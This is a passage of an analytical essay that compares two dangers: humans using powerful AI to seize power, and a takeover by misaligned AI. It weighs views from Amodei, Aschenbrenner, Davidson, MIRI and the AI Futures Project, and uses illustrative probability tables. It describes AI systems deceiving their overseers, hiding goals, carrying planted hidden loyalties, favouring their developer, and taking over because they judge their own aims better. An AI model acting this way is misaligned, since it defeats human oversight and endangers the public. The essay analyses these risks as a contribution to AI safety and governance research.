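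Amodei describes AI that is smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields and runs in millions of copies. He lists four tools that a ruler could get from it: armies of autonomous drones, surveillance of every conversation, propaganda fitted to each person, and superhuman advice on strategy. He then ranks the possible users "in order of severity", according to their access to AI, their political power and their record of repression:

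1. The Chinese Communist Party comes first. China is second only to the United States in AI, and its autocratic government already uses AI surveillance, including against the Uyghurs.
2. Democracies with leading AI come next. They need AI weapons to defend themselves, but so few people can operate these weapons that a government might get around the safeguards that stop it from using its army against citizens. In some democracies those safeguards are already eroding.
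3. Other undemocratic countries with large data centres follow. Most can't develop the best models, but they could seize the centres and run the models there.
4. AI companies come last. They have the models, the expertise and millions of users they could influence, but they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure.

Amodei writes that people should probably worry substantially more about seizures of power than about terrorists and other small groups using AI to cause destruction. He never makes the same comparison between seizures of power and misalignment, which he discusses first, and the list doesn't show which of the two he fears more.

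Amodei acknowledges that it's awkward for him to discuss AI companies as a threat. Davidson treats their leaders as some of the most likely plotters, while Amodei, who is one of those leaders, ranks the companies last. Still, Amodei wants companies to promise not to build up private stocks of military hardware, and not to let individuals use huge amounts of computing power without oversight. Both promises would make the coups in Davidson's report harder to carry out.

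The Decoder reports that critics accused Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition. Others pointed to its $200 million contract with the Pentagon and its partnership with Palantir, a company that helps US immigration authorities track migrants. These criticisms are reasons to examine Amodei's motives, but they don't show that his ranking is wrong. The second even supports his warning about democracies, since it concerns a democratic government's use of technology.

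### Aschenbrenner's trust in American institutions

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner bases his case against a Chinese lead on the military advantage superintelligence could give. He compares it to the coalition's advantage in the 1991 Gulf War, when armies with much newer technology defeated Iraq quickly and with few losses. Because AI could compress decades of military research into a few years, he expects even a short lead to be decisive.

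The near-permanent dictatorship he fears would rely on AI that watches every citizen for signs of dissent, and on robot soldiers and police that obey without question.

Aschenbrenner is much less worried about giving superintelligence to the US government. He argues that the constitution, courts and democratic norms have restrained it for more than two centuries, partly because generals would refuse illegal orders. He contrasts this with OpenAI's nonprofit board, which failed the first time anyone tested it. He adds that the American military could already seize power, and nobody proposes to prevent this by giving private companies nuclear weapons.

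The comparison with OpenAI is a fair argument against leaving superintelligence to a chief executive. The argument about generals is weaker, because the robot soldiers that Aschenbrenner expects to free a foreign dictator from the risk of disobedience could do the same for an American president. A long record of human officers obeying the law is little evidence of how an army without them would behave.

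### Would a Chinese lead be so bad?

*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a reply to Amodei, disputes the idea that an autocracy with powerful AI must threaten other countries. Amodei himself writes that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of AI repression in China. The reply argues that "authoritarian" describes how a government treats its own people, and that other countries should ask whether it is aggressive. Powerful AI might strengthen the Chinese government at home without giving Americans any reason to fear it.

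Amodei has at least a partial answer. He argues that a country whose AI outsmarted every rival could dominate them, and he doesn't want to bet on how its rulers would behave. He doubts that nuclear weapons would deter it, since AI might find submarines, disable the satellites that warn of an attack or manipulate the people who operate the weapons. He may be right about all this, but a country's ability to dominate its rivals doesn't show that China would do so.

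Davidson gave a better reason on the AXRP podcast to think that a country's government affects its behaviour abroad. If the United States remained a democracy, he doubts it would use superior AI to take everything from everyone else. Many powerful Americans value trade and like other countries, and competition between companies would keep down the price of the AI they sell abroad. A dictator could overrule those Americans and force the companies to charge as much as possible. Somebody who had just seized power would probably also be more aggressive than most people.

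That answer applies to an American dictator as much as to a Chinese one. Someone who accepts it has reason to fear both, and which is the greater danger depends on how likely each is to get the chance.

### What would change the order?

A Chinese government that wanted to rule the world with AI would first have to overtake the United States, whereas an American coup plotter would already be in the leading country but would have to take control of its government.

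In an invented example, there is a 20% chance that China takes the lead and an 80% chance that the United States keeps it. If China leads, there is a 50% chance that it dominates other countries, and if the United States leads, there is a 10% chance of a successful coup there. The overall chance is then 10% for foreign domination (0.20 × 0.50) and 8% for a coup at home (0.80 × 0.10). If the two are equally bad, foreign domination is the greater danger.

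People can rank these two dangers differently without disagreeing about alignment. A person who agrees with Aschenbrenner that American institutions would hold might lower the chance of a coup from 10% to 2%. The risk of a coup at home would then be 1.6%, and China would rank far ahead. A person who agrees with the reply to Amodei might lower the chance that China dominates others from 50% to 20%. The risk of foreign domination would then be 4%, and a coup would rank first.

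The chance of a coup depends largely on whether people can still refuse orders. Forethought's report doesn't assume they will lose that ability. It expects strong pressure to make military AI obey the law, and proposes that no single person should control enough robots for a coup. Davidson would have reason to lower his estimate of the risk if those rules worked, and Aschenbrenner would lose one of his main reasons for trusting the government if robots obeyed only the president. Whether military robots would obey the law or only the president seems to be the clearest crux between them.

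The size of the American lead is harder to use as a crux because it affects both risks. In September 2025, according to Axios (2025), Amodei thought chips might be the only advantage the United States still had over China, and said that letting companies sell them there could be the most disastrous national security decision of the presidential term. In January 2026 he wrote that China was several years behind in mass-producing advanced chips, and that the critical years for AI would probably fall within that period. Someone who believes this has good reason to support export controls.

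A lead that protects Americans from China can also help an American plotter, because no foreign AI would be strong enough to expose a hidden loyalty or resist a new dictator. A narrow lead can also create a danger at home, because an army that fears China is about to overtake it may rush out robots without proper safeguards, which is how Forethought's scenario of open loyalty begins. So someone who decides that China is closer than they thought should raise their estimate of the risk of foreign domination, and perhaps of a coup.

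Either dictatorship might last longer than past ones if it had powerful AI. Qureshi points out that earlier totalitarian governments, such as those in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, eventually fell. Amodei thinks a government with powerful AI might not, because it wouldn't need people to carry out its orders. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that such a government also wouldn't need healthy, empowered citizens to compete with other countries.

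These reasons apply equally to Chinese and American rulers. A foreign war also helped end Nazi Germany, but it wouldn't threaten a dictator whose AI was far ahead of everyone else's. In that respect, a dictator in the leading country is more dangerous than one in a country catching up. Amodei adds that several autocracies could each rule part of the world permanently without any of them winning. Someone who fears that outcome can't rely on a balance of power between countries, because it wouldn't protect people from their own government.

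Davidson considers executive coups in China and Russia a very large risk, because their leaders already have most of the power they would need. He told AXRP that preventing such coups sometimes feels hopeless. He still calls the United States the most important case. His 10% estimate covers only that country, so we can't infer from it that he thinks an American coup is more likely than a Chinese dictatorship strengthened by AI. He may focus on the United States partly because he thinks people can still do something there.

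Amodei's view falls between Davidson's and Aschenbrenner's. Like Davidson, he fears that a few people could run an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. But he sees fewer obstacles to this in China, because it already has an autocratic government and a surveillance state. He therefore wants to arm democracies with AI but ban them from using it for mass surveillance or propaganda at home.

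### Should the United States have one national AI project?

The two fears lead to different advice about whether to create a single national project. If the government merged the leading companies, it could combine their computing power and protect their secrets better. The companies would also stop racing one another, which could leave more time for safety work. Someone who mainly fears China therefore has good reasons to support a merger.

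The merger would also remove many of the people who could detect or stop a coup. Forethought explains that no other developer would have AI good enough to check the project's models for hidden loyalties. The army would depend on one supplier, so a single flaw could affect all its weapons. The project would have no competitors and less reason to share its best AI with outsiders. A long lead over China would make this worse, because a few officials could keep the most powerful AI to themselves for years.

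The earlier example shows how the two effects could balance. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a merger halves the chance that China takes the lead, from 20% to 10%, but raises the chance of a coup if the United States leads from 10% to 15%. Strong checks on the project might instead lower the chance of a coup to 8%.

| | Several companies | One project | One project with strong checks |
|---|---|---|---|
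| China takes the lead | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| China dominates others | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Coup at home | 8% | 13.5% | 7.2% |
| Either | 18% | 18.5% | 12.2% |

Without strong checks, the merger leaves the total risk almost unchanged, because it replaces some of the risk from China with a risk from the American government. People with different estimates could reach opposite judgments of the merger. Someone who shared Aschenbrenner's confidence, and kept the chance of a coup at 2% with or without a merger, would see the total fall from 11.6% to 6.8%. Someone who thought China would dominate others only 20% of the time would see it rise from 12% to 15.5%.

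Davidson told AXRP that a carefully designed national project could reduce the risk of a coup, because the current arrangement is so poor. Little now stops a company's leaders from misusing their AI, or a president from demanding models without safeguards. But he thinks several regulated projects would probably be safer still. For instance, two companies could check each other's models for hidden loyalties, and one company's AI could control a military robot while the other's could shut it down.

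Hadshar is also sceptical of a Manhattan Project for AI. She told Qureshi that she prefers something like Intelsat, the international organisation that set up a shared satellite network. An international body would pay several competing companies to develop AI, so no single government or company would control all of it. Amodei and Aschenbrenner are unlikely to rely on this plan because it needs countries to cooperate. Amodei is sceptical of most international cooperation on AI, and Aschenbrenner expects China to race.

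The checks in the table's last column would also have to survive a president who wanted to remove them. Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power. It expects some to be harder to remove, such as legislative oversight and contract terms that a government can't change alone. Several independent companies could refuse a president's demands or warn the public. After a merger, refusing or warning the public would be up to the project's own staff, and AI might already have replaced most of them.

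## Why does MIRI worry less than the AI 2027 authors about who controls aligned AI?

Davidson, Amodei and Aschenbrenner disagree about whom to trust with very powerful AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), doubt that the question will ever matter, because they expect a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods to obey nobody, whether its makers are Chinese officials, an American president or a company in California.

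The AI Futures Project is almost as pessimistic as MIRI. It is a small nonprofit founded by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and it became famous for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander et al., 2025), a detailed story about how superintelligence might arrive. In the ending the team wrote first, AI kills everyone. But the project has also written a lot about company heads and presidents who might use obedient AI to rule the world. The two groups know each other's arguments well, and Thomas Larsen, one of the five *AI 2027* authors, used to do safety research at MIRI.

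### How closely do they agree about alignment?

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares limit the title's claim to builders who use something like current techniques and know about as little as people do now. They think alignment is possible in principle but far beyond anyone's present ability.

In 2021, Soares put the chance of a catastrophe by 2070 at more than 77%. That estimate allowed for the possibility that nobody would build such an AI by then, so his probability of catastrophe if somebody did must have been at least as high.

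Kokotajlo told *The New York Times* in June 2024 that he saw a 70% chance of advanced AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity. In July 2026, he told Luisa Rodriguez in the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that AIs would more likely than not turn on people under current conditions, and that he didn't expect anyone to solve the problem in time.

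His co-author Scott Alexander has been more hopeful. In a March 2023 essay, Alexander put the risk at around 33% and guessed that Yudkowsky's figure was above 90%. Alexander's estimate is older than "AI 2027", so he may have changed his mind, but it suggests that the project's authors have different estimates of the risk.

The AI 2027 authors agree with MIRI that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence. A reader once asked the AI Futures Project whether aligning one to a single person might be simpler than aligning it to a complex set of values such as liberal democracy. The project replied that nobody knows how to do even that, and that this is probably the hard part of the problem.

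Kokotajlo also shares MIRI's fear that a misaligned AI could hide its goals until it no longer needed to. He expects developers to have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and sometimes to restart a training run with a different design. Safety measures may themselves slow development. He thinks developers probably can't align a superintelligence while building it as fast as possible.

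The two sides disagree about what people could do with more time. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could solve alignment in a decade alone. But he finds it plausible that they could solve it in a few years if they had a billion AI researchers that were as capable as humans, thought a hundred times as fast and honestly tried to help. MIRI's leaders don't expect people to get such helpers.

Both sides expect the present course to end in a takeover by misaligned AI, but Yudkowsky and Soares think this is nearly certain, while the AI Futures Project sees a real chance of avoiding it.

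### The hopeful ending of "AI 2027"

"AI 2027" follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain, which uses AI to speed up its AI research. Its American rivals are three to nine months behind, and the leading Chinese company is about six months behind. In autumn 2027, OpenBrain's safety staff find signs that its latest system, Agent-4, is deceiving them. A committee of company leaders and government officials must decide whether to keep using it.

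In the "race" ending they do, and an AI descended from Agent-4 eventually kills humanity with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, they regain control as follows:

1. The company cuts off the shared memory through which copies of Agent-4 exchange thoughts. The copies now have to write to one another in English, which people can read.
2. Outside experts join the alignment team. They catch Agent-4 lying about its research, and the company shuts it down.
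3. The company goes back to older, weaker models and builds a new one that reasons in readable English. This model is still misaligned, but it can't keep its thoughts to itself.
4. The team learns enough from those thoughts to train a successor that actually has the right goals. More capable successors follow, and within months one of them is superintelligent.

The United States keeps its lead despite the delay because the president transfers most of the other American companies' computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%. The American superintelligence later makes a deal with China's misaligned superintelligence, and most people end up rich and safe.

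The members of the committee gradually realise what they control. The instructions given to the AI are vague about whose orders come first, and a few members daydream about taking over the world. They end up sharing control, with OpenBrain's chief executive as only one member of the group. *Superintelligence soon*, a sceptical commentary, picks out a darker possibility that the authors mention, which is that the committee "could rely on fully loyal ASIs to maintain their power". (An ASI is an artificial superintelligence.)

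Kokotajlo and colleagues didn't write this ending as a forecast. They say they finished the race ending first, then added a more hopeful branch that starts from roughly the same premises. They have also said that it makes optimistic assumptions about alignment and that they don't endorse many of the things people do in it. They consider it a flaw in that world that the committee ends up with so much power.

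The most optimistic part of the story is probably its speed. People go from catching a deceptive AI to having a trustworthy superintelligence in well under a year. Kokotajlo, the story's lead author, doesn't seem to believe in this schedule, even though it saves everyone in the story. When Rodriguez asked him in 2026 why people couldn't solve alignment in a few months, he answered, "Are you crazy?" and said it would probably take more than a year.

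Still, the ending explains why his group thinks about power. Once they had imagined a world in which alignment works, they had to decide who would give the AI orders, and the most natural answer was a few officials and executives whom nobody had elected to do that.

### Why secrecy makes both dangers worse

Kokotajlo published the essay *Training AGI in Secret Would Be Unsafe and Unethical* in April 2025, the same month as "AI 2027". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI at least as good as human experts at nearly all mental work. He expected a company to use its first AGI internally, mainly for AI research, while the public knew little about it.

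He objected to this for two reasons. If only a few dozen people know what the system can do, only they can look for signs of misalignment, and they work for a company that wants to win a race. The same few people also decide what the AI should value and whom it should obey, and outsiders can't object because they don't know about these decisions.

Secrecy may not even keep the technology from China. Rodriguez reports that security experts at leading AI companies have told Kokotajlo that Chinese spies have probably already infiltrated the companies. If they are right, the companies may be hiding their work from independent scientists and voters more effectively than from China.

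Kokotajlo told her that companies might run enormous numbers of copies of a few models, so that the values of "one to 10 minds" would direct all the work. He then asked who gets to choose those values. Nobody does yet, because nobody has solved alignment. He was describing MIRI's fear and Davidson's fear as two possible answers to that question.

The AI Futures Project explored the second answer in Alex Kastner's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (October 2025). Kastner assumes that alignment works. The chief executive then gives the company's AI a hidden loyalty, as in Davidson's scenario, and becomes the effective ruler of the world without most people noticing. Team members estimate a 2% to 20% chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator, provided no AI takes over first. Their estimates would be higher if they included small groups.

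Readers suggested versions the scenario leaves out. The plotter might be a president. The company's other leaders might know about the AI's loyalty to the plotter and accept it, since companies didn't have to publish the instructions they give their models. Or two or three companies might have equally good AI, but only one might have a power-hungry leader. This last case might be much less dangerous, because the other companies' AI could help expose or resist the plotter.

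### Slowing down until 2040

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published its next big scenario, *AI 2040*, which describes how the United States and China could agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The authors call it Plan A because they recommend it rather than predict it. According to 80,000 Hours, they give something like it only a 5–20% chance of happening.

In the interview, Kokotajlo listed the five problems that worry him most about building superintelligence and put them in order:

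1. People lose control of the AI.
2. A few people gain extreme power.
3. The prospect of one country getting superintelligence first leads to a third world war.
4. Nearly everyone loses their job, along with the political influence that comes from being useful.
5. Terrorists, criminals and small rogue states misuse AI.

Like MIRI, Kokotajlo ranks misalignment first among AI risks, but he ranks concentrated power second, ahead of a world war. Few other researchers have ranked the risks so explicitly.

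Under Plan A's four principles, countries would ban intelligence explosions, make AI companies publish how they train their models, let other companies and countries catch up, and keep the arrangement reversible. To keep it reversible, America would build its new data centres in Mongolia, and China would build its own in Canada, so that each could easily lose them to its rival if the deal collapsed.

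Kokotajlo thinks the first two principles reduce both of the risks he fears most. A ban on intelligence explosions gives researchers time to work on alignment. It also makes a lead less dangerous, because at a normal pace of progress a company six months ahead can't take over the world.

He gives a modest example of what openness about training could prevent. In a recent experiment, researchers asked Claude to help someone choose between a better-paid job and one they felt more passionate about. Claude recommended the better-paid job more often, and found more research to support that choice, when that job was at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, than when it was at OpenAI. The effect wasn't large, but a similar bias towards a political candidate could matter across millions of conversations. If Anthropic had to publish its training process, outsiders could check whether anyone had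 introduced the bias on purpose.

Kokotajlo's co-authors thought ordinary auditors could probably do much of this checking. Kokotajlo didn't trust auditors enough, because a company or government might corrupt them. He also admitted that openness alone wouldn't stop a president determined to become a dictator.

In *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a critic complained that the plan leaves too much to bargaining between governments. One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better idea. This reliance on bargaining leaves a gap in the plan's protection against dictators, because the governments that bargain over the rules include some of the people who might abuse them.

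The project has also tried out its ideas in about a hundred role-playing games, with people playing presidents, company heads and AIs. Most games begin a few months before AI can do AI research without human help. By the end, the players have usually given the AIs so much authority that the AIs could easily take over if they wanted to. The person playing the AIs decides whether they want to, and if the AIs are aligned, the struggle among the humans continues. In one game that began with Plan A, alignment worked, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping.

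The games can't show how likely any of this is, because a player chooses whether the AIs are aligned. But they may well explain the project's interest in power, since people who repeatedly play out cases in which alignment works also see what goes wrong next.

### How MIRI answers the question of control

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the AI would pursue goals its builder did not intend, whether the builder was kind or cruel. The word "anyone" in the title reflects this view.

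Yudkowsky did consider who should control a superintelligence, so MIRI's lesser worry doesn't come from overlooking the question. His answer, in principle, was that no particular person should control it. In 2004 he proposed that it should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would agree on if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. One of his stated reasons was that people would otherwise have a motive to fight over who got to program it. He also didn't want the programmers to hijack humanity's future.

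By 2022 he thought this was far too difficult for a first attempt. In a list of reasons to expect disaster, he wrote that he would accept a powerful AI that performed some world-saving task with less than a 50% chance of killing over a billion people. Because he would accept odds that bad, he has little reason to focus on whether the AI's owner believes in democracy.

Others at MIRI do mention power. In a 2025 research agenda on governance, Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher named authoritarian lock-in, meaning a permanent dictatorship, as one of four sources of catastrophe, alongside loss of control, misuse and war. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI have also drafted an international agreement that would halt dangerous AI development. In summarising the dangers, they put human extinction from misaligned superintelligence first, followed by geopolitical instability and misuse by malicious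 actors, and don't list dictatorship separately.

The clearest exchange about power came after the philosopher William MacAskill criticized the book. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* defends the book and accuses him of assuming several things at once, including that the people who build superintelligence will use their power wisely and won't fall into other traps. It adds that it seems hard to be more than 90% confident that all of this will go right, which leaves at least a 10% chance of ruin. MacAskill protested that he had never been so optimistic. He expects people to ruin the future even if alignment turns out fine.

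So the book's defender was happy to use the danger of human power as a secondary argument against racing to superintelligence. A hypothetical calculation shows why someone at MIRI might consider it secondary. Suppose a good future requires both an aligned AI and owners who use it well, and the owners would behave well half the time. If the chance of alignment is 5%, replacing them with perfect owners raises the chance of a good future from 2.5% to 5%. If the chance of alignment is 50%, the same change raises the chance of a good future from 25% to 50%.

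### One policy against both dangers

MIRI also has a practical reason to say less about who would control aligned AI. It wants countries to agree to a treaty banning superintelligence until it can be built safely. While the ban holds, nobody can use a superintelligence to seize power, so people who fear a dictator and people who fear the AI itself could support the same treaty.

Kokotajlo mostly accepts this. He calls a complete shutdown Plan S, and told Rodriguez that it might be even better than Plan A at preventing concentrated power. He prefers Plan A mainly because he doesn't expect a shutdown to last. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the authors' comparison of a shutdown to the START treaties on nuclear weapons, which collapsed after thirty years. The authors think even a well-run shutdown could plausibly collapse within about a decade, and the race would then restart, perhaps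 in worse conditions.

Governments would still pose a danger under either treaty, because officials would need the authority to inspect data centres and stop research. In his 2023 article for *Time*, Yudkowsky wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. People who worry mainly about state power might find such a treaty frightening, but Yudkowsky thinks it is worth the risk because he expects everyone to die without one.

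Rodriguez raised a similar worry that Plan A's strong role for governments might look like the lesser evil only to someone who thinks alignment is very hard. Kokotajlo called this "totally false". He argued that people who expect AI to be easy to control should still support the plan, because it prevents any company or president from getting far ahead of everyone else. This suggests that he would still worry about concentrated power even if he came to think alignment was much easier.

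A ban also postpones MIRI's hardest question about power, which is who decides what the first superintelligence should do. Somebody will still have to decide that if researchers solve alignment after thirty years. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed building the wishes of all humanity into the AI, but governments with soldiers and data centres might not agree.

### Putting the estimates into the model

In the break-even model, *m* is the probability of misaligned takeover and *g* is the probability of a power grab if AI obeys someone. MIRI's leaders consider misaligned takeover "nearly certain", which an *m* of 0.95 can represent. At that *m* and Karl's *g* of 0.30, a power grab would have to be about 63 times as bad as a misaligned takeover to rank first. Even if a power grab were certain whenever AI obeyed someone, it would have to be 19 times as bad.

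The AI Futures Project's estimates for a dictatorial chief executive give two more realistic values of *g*, 2% and 20%. These estimates leave out presidents and groups of plotters, so they are probably too low for power grabs in general. The other values of *m* in this table are Alexander's 33% from 2023, Kokotajlo's 70% from 2024, and the lowest figure that fits Kokotajlo's "more likely than not" from 2026.

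| Chance of misaligned takeover | Chance of a power grab at *g* = 2% | Chance of a power grab at *g* = 20% | How bad a power grab must be to rank first, at *g* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.1% | 1% | 95 times as bad |
| 70% | 0.6% | 6% | 12 times as bad |
| 50% | 1% | 10% | 5 times as bad |
| 33% | 1.3% | 13% | 2.5 times as bad |

Kokotajlo's 70% and Alexander's 33% covered AI catastrophes in general, so their estimates for misaligned takeover alone may be lower. If so, power grabs would matter somewhat more in their rows.

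If the two dangers are equally bad, misalignment ranks first in every row, which fits what Kokotajlo says. MIRI and the AI Futures Project therefore largely agree that misalignment comes first, but disagree about how much the second danger matters.

Their views of alignment are enough to produce a large difference in how likely they think a power grab is. Two people could agree about courts, armies and chief executives, and both put *g*, the chance of a power grab if there is no misaligned takeover, at 20%. If one of them puts misaligned takeover at 95% and the other at 50%, the first should expect a power grab with a 1% chance and the second with a 10% chance.

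But the AI Futures Project's members differ just as much about power. Their highest guess about a chief executive is ten times their lowest. A member who put *m* at 50% and *g* at 2% would estimate a 1% chance of a power grab, the same as someone at MIRI who put *m* at 95% and *g* at 20%. So a low estimate of the danger from human power could come from either pessimism about alignment or optimism about politics.

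The comparison changes again if governments follow Kokotajlo's advice. He puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15%. If all of that were misaligned takeover, a power grab would rank first for anyone who put *g* above about 18%, because 0.15 / 0.85 ≈ 0.18. The project's highest guess for a chief executive is higher than that. Plan A should also lower *g*, since it keeps companies and countries close together, so dictatorship would not necessarily become the greater danger. But a plan that made AI much safer and ignored its owners could easily make dictatorship the greater danger, which is a good reason for the project to spend so much effort on both safety and ownership.

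### What happens if alignment only half works?

A single probability doesn't show an important disagreement about the stage before superintelligence. Plan A relies on that stage, in which developers would first build AIs about as good as the best human experts, probably in the mid-2030s, and have other AIs watch them for bad behaviour. These AIs would be "genuinely, if not robustly" aligned, in Kokotajlo's words. They would honestly try to help, though nobody could be sure how they would behave in every situation. Vast numbers of them would then work out how to align a superintelligence properly.

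Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that, as he understands MIRI's objection, this plan would fail before the first honest experts exist, because the people in charge would approve an AI that seemed aligned but wasn't. That AI would then do the research that everything else depends on.

This step also determines how much time people have to abuse their power. If Kokotajlo is right that it can succeed, billions of obedient AI experts could work for somebody for several years. In Plan A, the world holds AI at that level for as long as it needs to, while the economy doubles every year and only 8% of Americans still have jobs. A president or company head could do enormous damage in that time without building a superintelligence. If MIRI is right, nobody will get obedient AI experts, and the people who think they control them will be mistaken.

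MIRI's argument is weaker for less advanced AI. The drones and surveillance systems that worry Amodei may not have to be smarter than people to help a dictator. Even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that nobody can control a superintelligence, a government could use weaker AI to end elections. They might answer that a ruler who did this would eventually build a superintelligence and lose everything to it. That is plausible if the ruler is racing against rivals, but a dictator who was already secure might see the danger and stop.

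There is little sign that the two groups disagree about human nature. The book's defender doubts that builders would use their power wisely, and the AI Futures Project expresses the same doubt at greater length. Yudkowsky and Soares have not given a value of *g*, so it remains possible that they also trust governments or companies more than Kokotajlo does. But their main arguments do not rely on such trust, and Yudkowsky's old worry about programmers hijacking the future is evidence against it.

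Alignment difficulty therefore explains most of the gap, and the crux seems to be the chance of getting honest, human-level AI researchers. If Soares came to expect such researchers, he would have to take the question of who owns them much more seriously. If Kokotajlo stopped expecting them, he could no longer count on Plan A's main source of alignment research. He would then have good reason to move closer to MIRI's shutdown, though he would still have to explain how to make it last. Plan A itself says that the choice between a slowdown and a shutdown may depend on how hard alignment and control are, and on whether a deal between the United States and China would last.

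## Is a takeover by a human worse than a takeover by an AI?

The rankings for MIRI and the AI Futures Project assumed that a power grab and a misaligned takeover would be equally bad. Not everyone accepts that, and changing the relative badness of a power grab (*s* in the break-even model) can by itself reverse a ranking.

The value of *s* depends on more than beliefs about politics or machine learning. Davidson said on AXRP that whether it is better for a president to keep power after a coup or lose it to misaligned AI depends on "various philosophical considerations".

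### Three ways to measure the damage

People who call one takeover worse than another may have any of three measures in mind:

- **Deaths now:** how many people the takeover kills.
- **Welfare under the result:** how well the survivors live.
- **Long-run value:** how good the whole future is, possibly over billions of years and many galaxies, including the lives of minds that aren't human.

The harm of a takeover is the difference between what happens after it and what would have happened without it. The ratio *s* is the harm of a human takeover divided by the harm of an AI takeover, and each measure of harm gives its own *s*.

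In one hypothetical takeover, a dictator kills 200 million people while seizing power and rules the rest through fear. He takes little interest in distant planets, so the people who later settle there live fairly well. In another, an AI kills 4 billion people who are in its way, leaves the survivors a comfortable territory, and fills the rest of the galaxy with machinery that feels nothing. The last column of the table uses Karl's estimate of a 30% chance of a power grab if AI obeys someone.

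| Measure | No takeover | Dictator | AI | *s* | Karl's break-even *m* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 0 | 200 million | 4 billion | 0.05 | 1.5% |
| Survivors' welfare, out of 10 | 8 | 3 | 6 | 2.5 | 43% |
| Share of the best possible future | 15% | 6% | 0% | 0.6 | 15% |

The AI is worse by deaths and by long-run value, but the dictator is worse for the survivors. Karl puts *m* at 20%, so he would rank the power grab first only if he judged by the survivors' welfare. But if the AI's machines were conscious and enjoyed their existence, its future might be worth 10% instead of nothing. The *s* in the last row would then be 1.8 and the break-even point 35%, so Karl would also rank the power grab first by long-run value.

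### What kind of person would seize power?

Davidson compares the two takeovers mostly by the moral character of whoever wins and by what they would do with the long-run future. He starts by claiming that today's AI systems live up to human moral standards better than humans do, and attributes this to how each learned to behave. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty in humans. People also learn that they can get away with some selfishness, since nobody can read their thoughts or watch them all the time. Developers can watch an AI much more closely and try to reward only good behaviour.

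Most people would never try to take over the world, and perhaps most AIs wouldn't either, so Davidson compares the kind of human who would seize power with the kind of AI that would. He expects the human to be self-obsessed and to have "dark triad" traits (narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy). Such a person might want revenge or enjoy cruelty, which Davidson considers less likely in an AI. However, people like this often mistreat others to get ahead, and a ruler who already had everything would have less reason to do that.

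Davidson distinguishes between teaching an AI to accept correction and respect the law and teaching it to have good aims. An AI could learn good aims without learning to accept correction, and take over because it thinks it would do more good in charge. So he treats a takeover as strong evidence that the AI didn't learn to accept correction, but only moderate evidence that its aims are bad.

Davidson also considers an argument against his own view. People know roughly what humans value, such as friendship, love and games, but much less about what future AIs will value. Even if AIs have better values on average, those values may vary more, and the AIs that take over could come from the worst end of the range. Davidson draws a graph in which this makes the AI takeover worse. He then argues that the graph overstates the problem, because whether someone seizes power depends more on their respect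 for rules than on how good their aims are.

Davidson also gives a lot of weight to competence. A human ruler might make disastrous mistakes, for example in handling threats, while an AI able to take over would have to be extremely smart. He admits that a human who followed AI advice could do equally well, but Byrnes's example of Hugo Chávez suggests that some rulers wouldn't follow it.

Davidson leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one. One reader in the LessWrong discussion of his note concluded from the same arguments that a human takeover would be better on average, but was very uncertain.

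### Are today's AIs good evidence?

Another reader of Davidson's note collected experiments in which language models played games that test cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. GPT-3.5 cooperated about 65% of the time, compared with 37% for humans. In another game, players choose whether to donate to one another. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to cooperate over several generations, while groups of GPT-4o stopped cooperating.

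The reader guessed that Claude was probably more altruistic than the typical Western human, but pointed out that the models had nothing to lose. The models are also old, and none had real power. An AI that planned to take over would have good reason to cooperate in such games whatever its aims, so the results are weak evidence about the AIs that matter for *s*.

Davidson himself worries that future training will do less to make AI kind. As developers run out of internet text, they may train AI mainly on tasks that a computer can mark, such as programming. This rewards an AI for making steady progress and for avoiding anything the task doesn't require. If such an AI took over, it might use most of the universe for something people would consider worthless. Davidson still expects it to have learned some concern for people, so he thinks it would waste large parts of the future but also create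 a lot of value. As one remedy, he suggests training programming AIs in a simulated company, where they would deal with colleagues and customers and would sometimes be graded on honesty and kindness.

Evidence since he wrote the note supports both sides. Leike's results suggest that developers can train away most flagrant misbehaviour, but Greenblatt's complaints about newer models make it hard to keep describing AI as more honest than people.

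### Would a human ruler keep people alive?

Some readers of Davidson's note thought he had paid too little attention to extinction. One of them argued that almost no competent human wants humanity to die out, whereas many goals an AI might acquire by accident would lead to that. Once people have food and safety, most of what they want involves other people, and even a tyrant who wants to be loved or feared needs others to be alive.

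Another reader replied that no human has ever had enough power to do without everyone else. Hitler protected his inner circle, but he also needed its cooperation. If he could have replaced anyone with an AI, the reader thought, he might have killed more than 95% of humanity. AI companions could be friendlier and funnier than human ones, so a lonely tyrant might not miss people. The reader added that if the survivors had almost no power, the result wouldn't be much better than extinction.

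The first reader thought killing 95% of people would be very different from killing everyone, because the survivors of a tyranny might one day escape it, while extinction is permanent. The readers were using different measures. Killing 95% of people is nearly as bad as killing everyone when measured by deaths, but it could be far less bad for long-run value if the tyranny eventually ends. Powerful AI makes that less likely, since it could protect a ruler from assassins and perhaps from old age.

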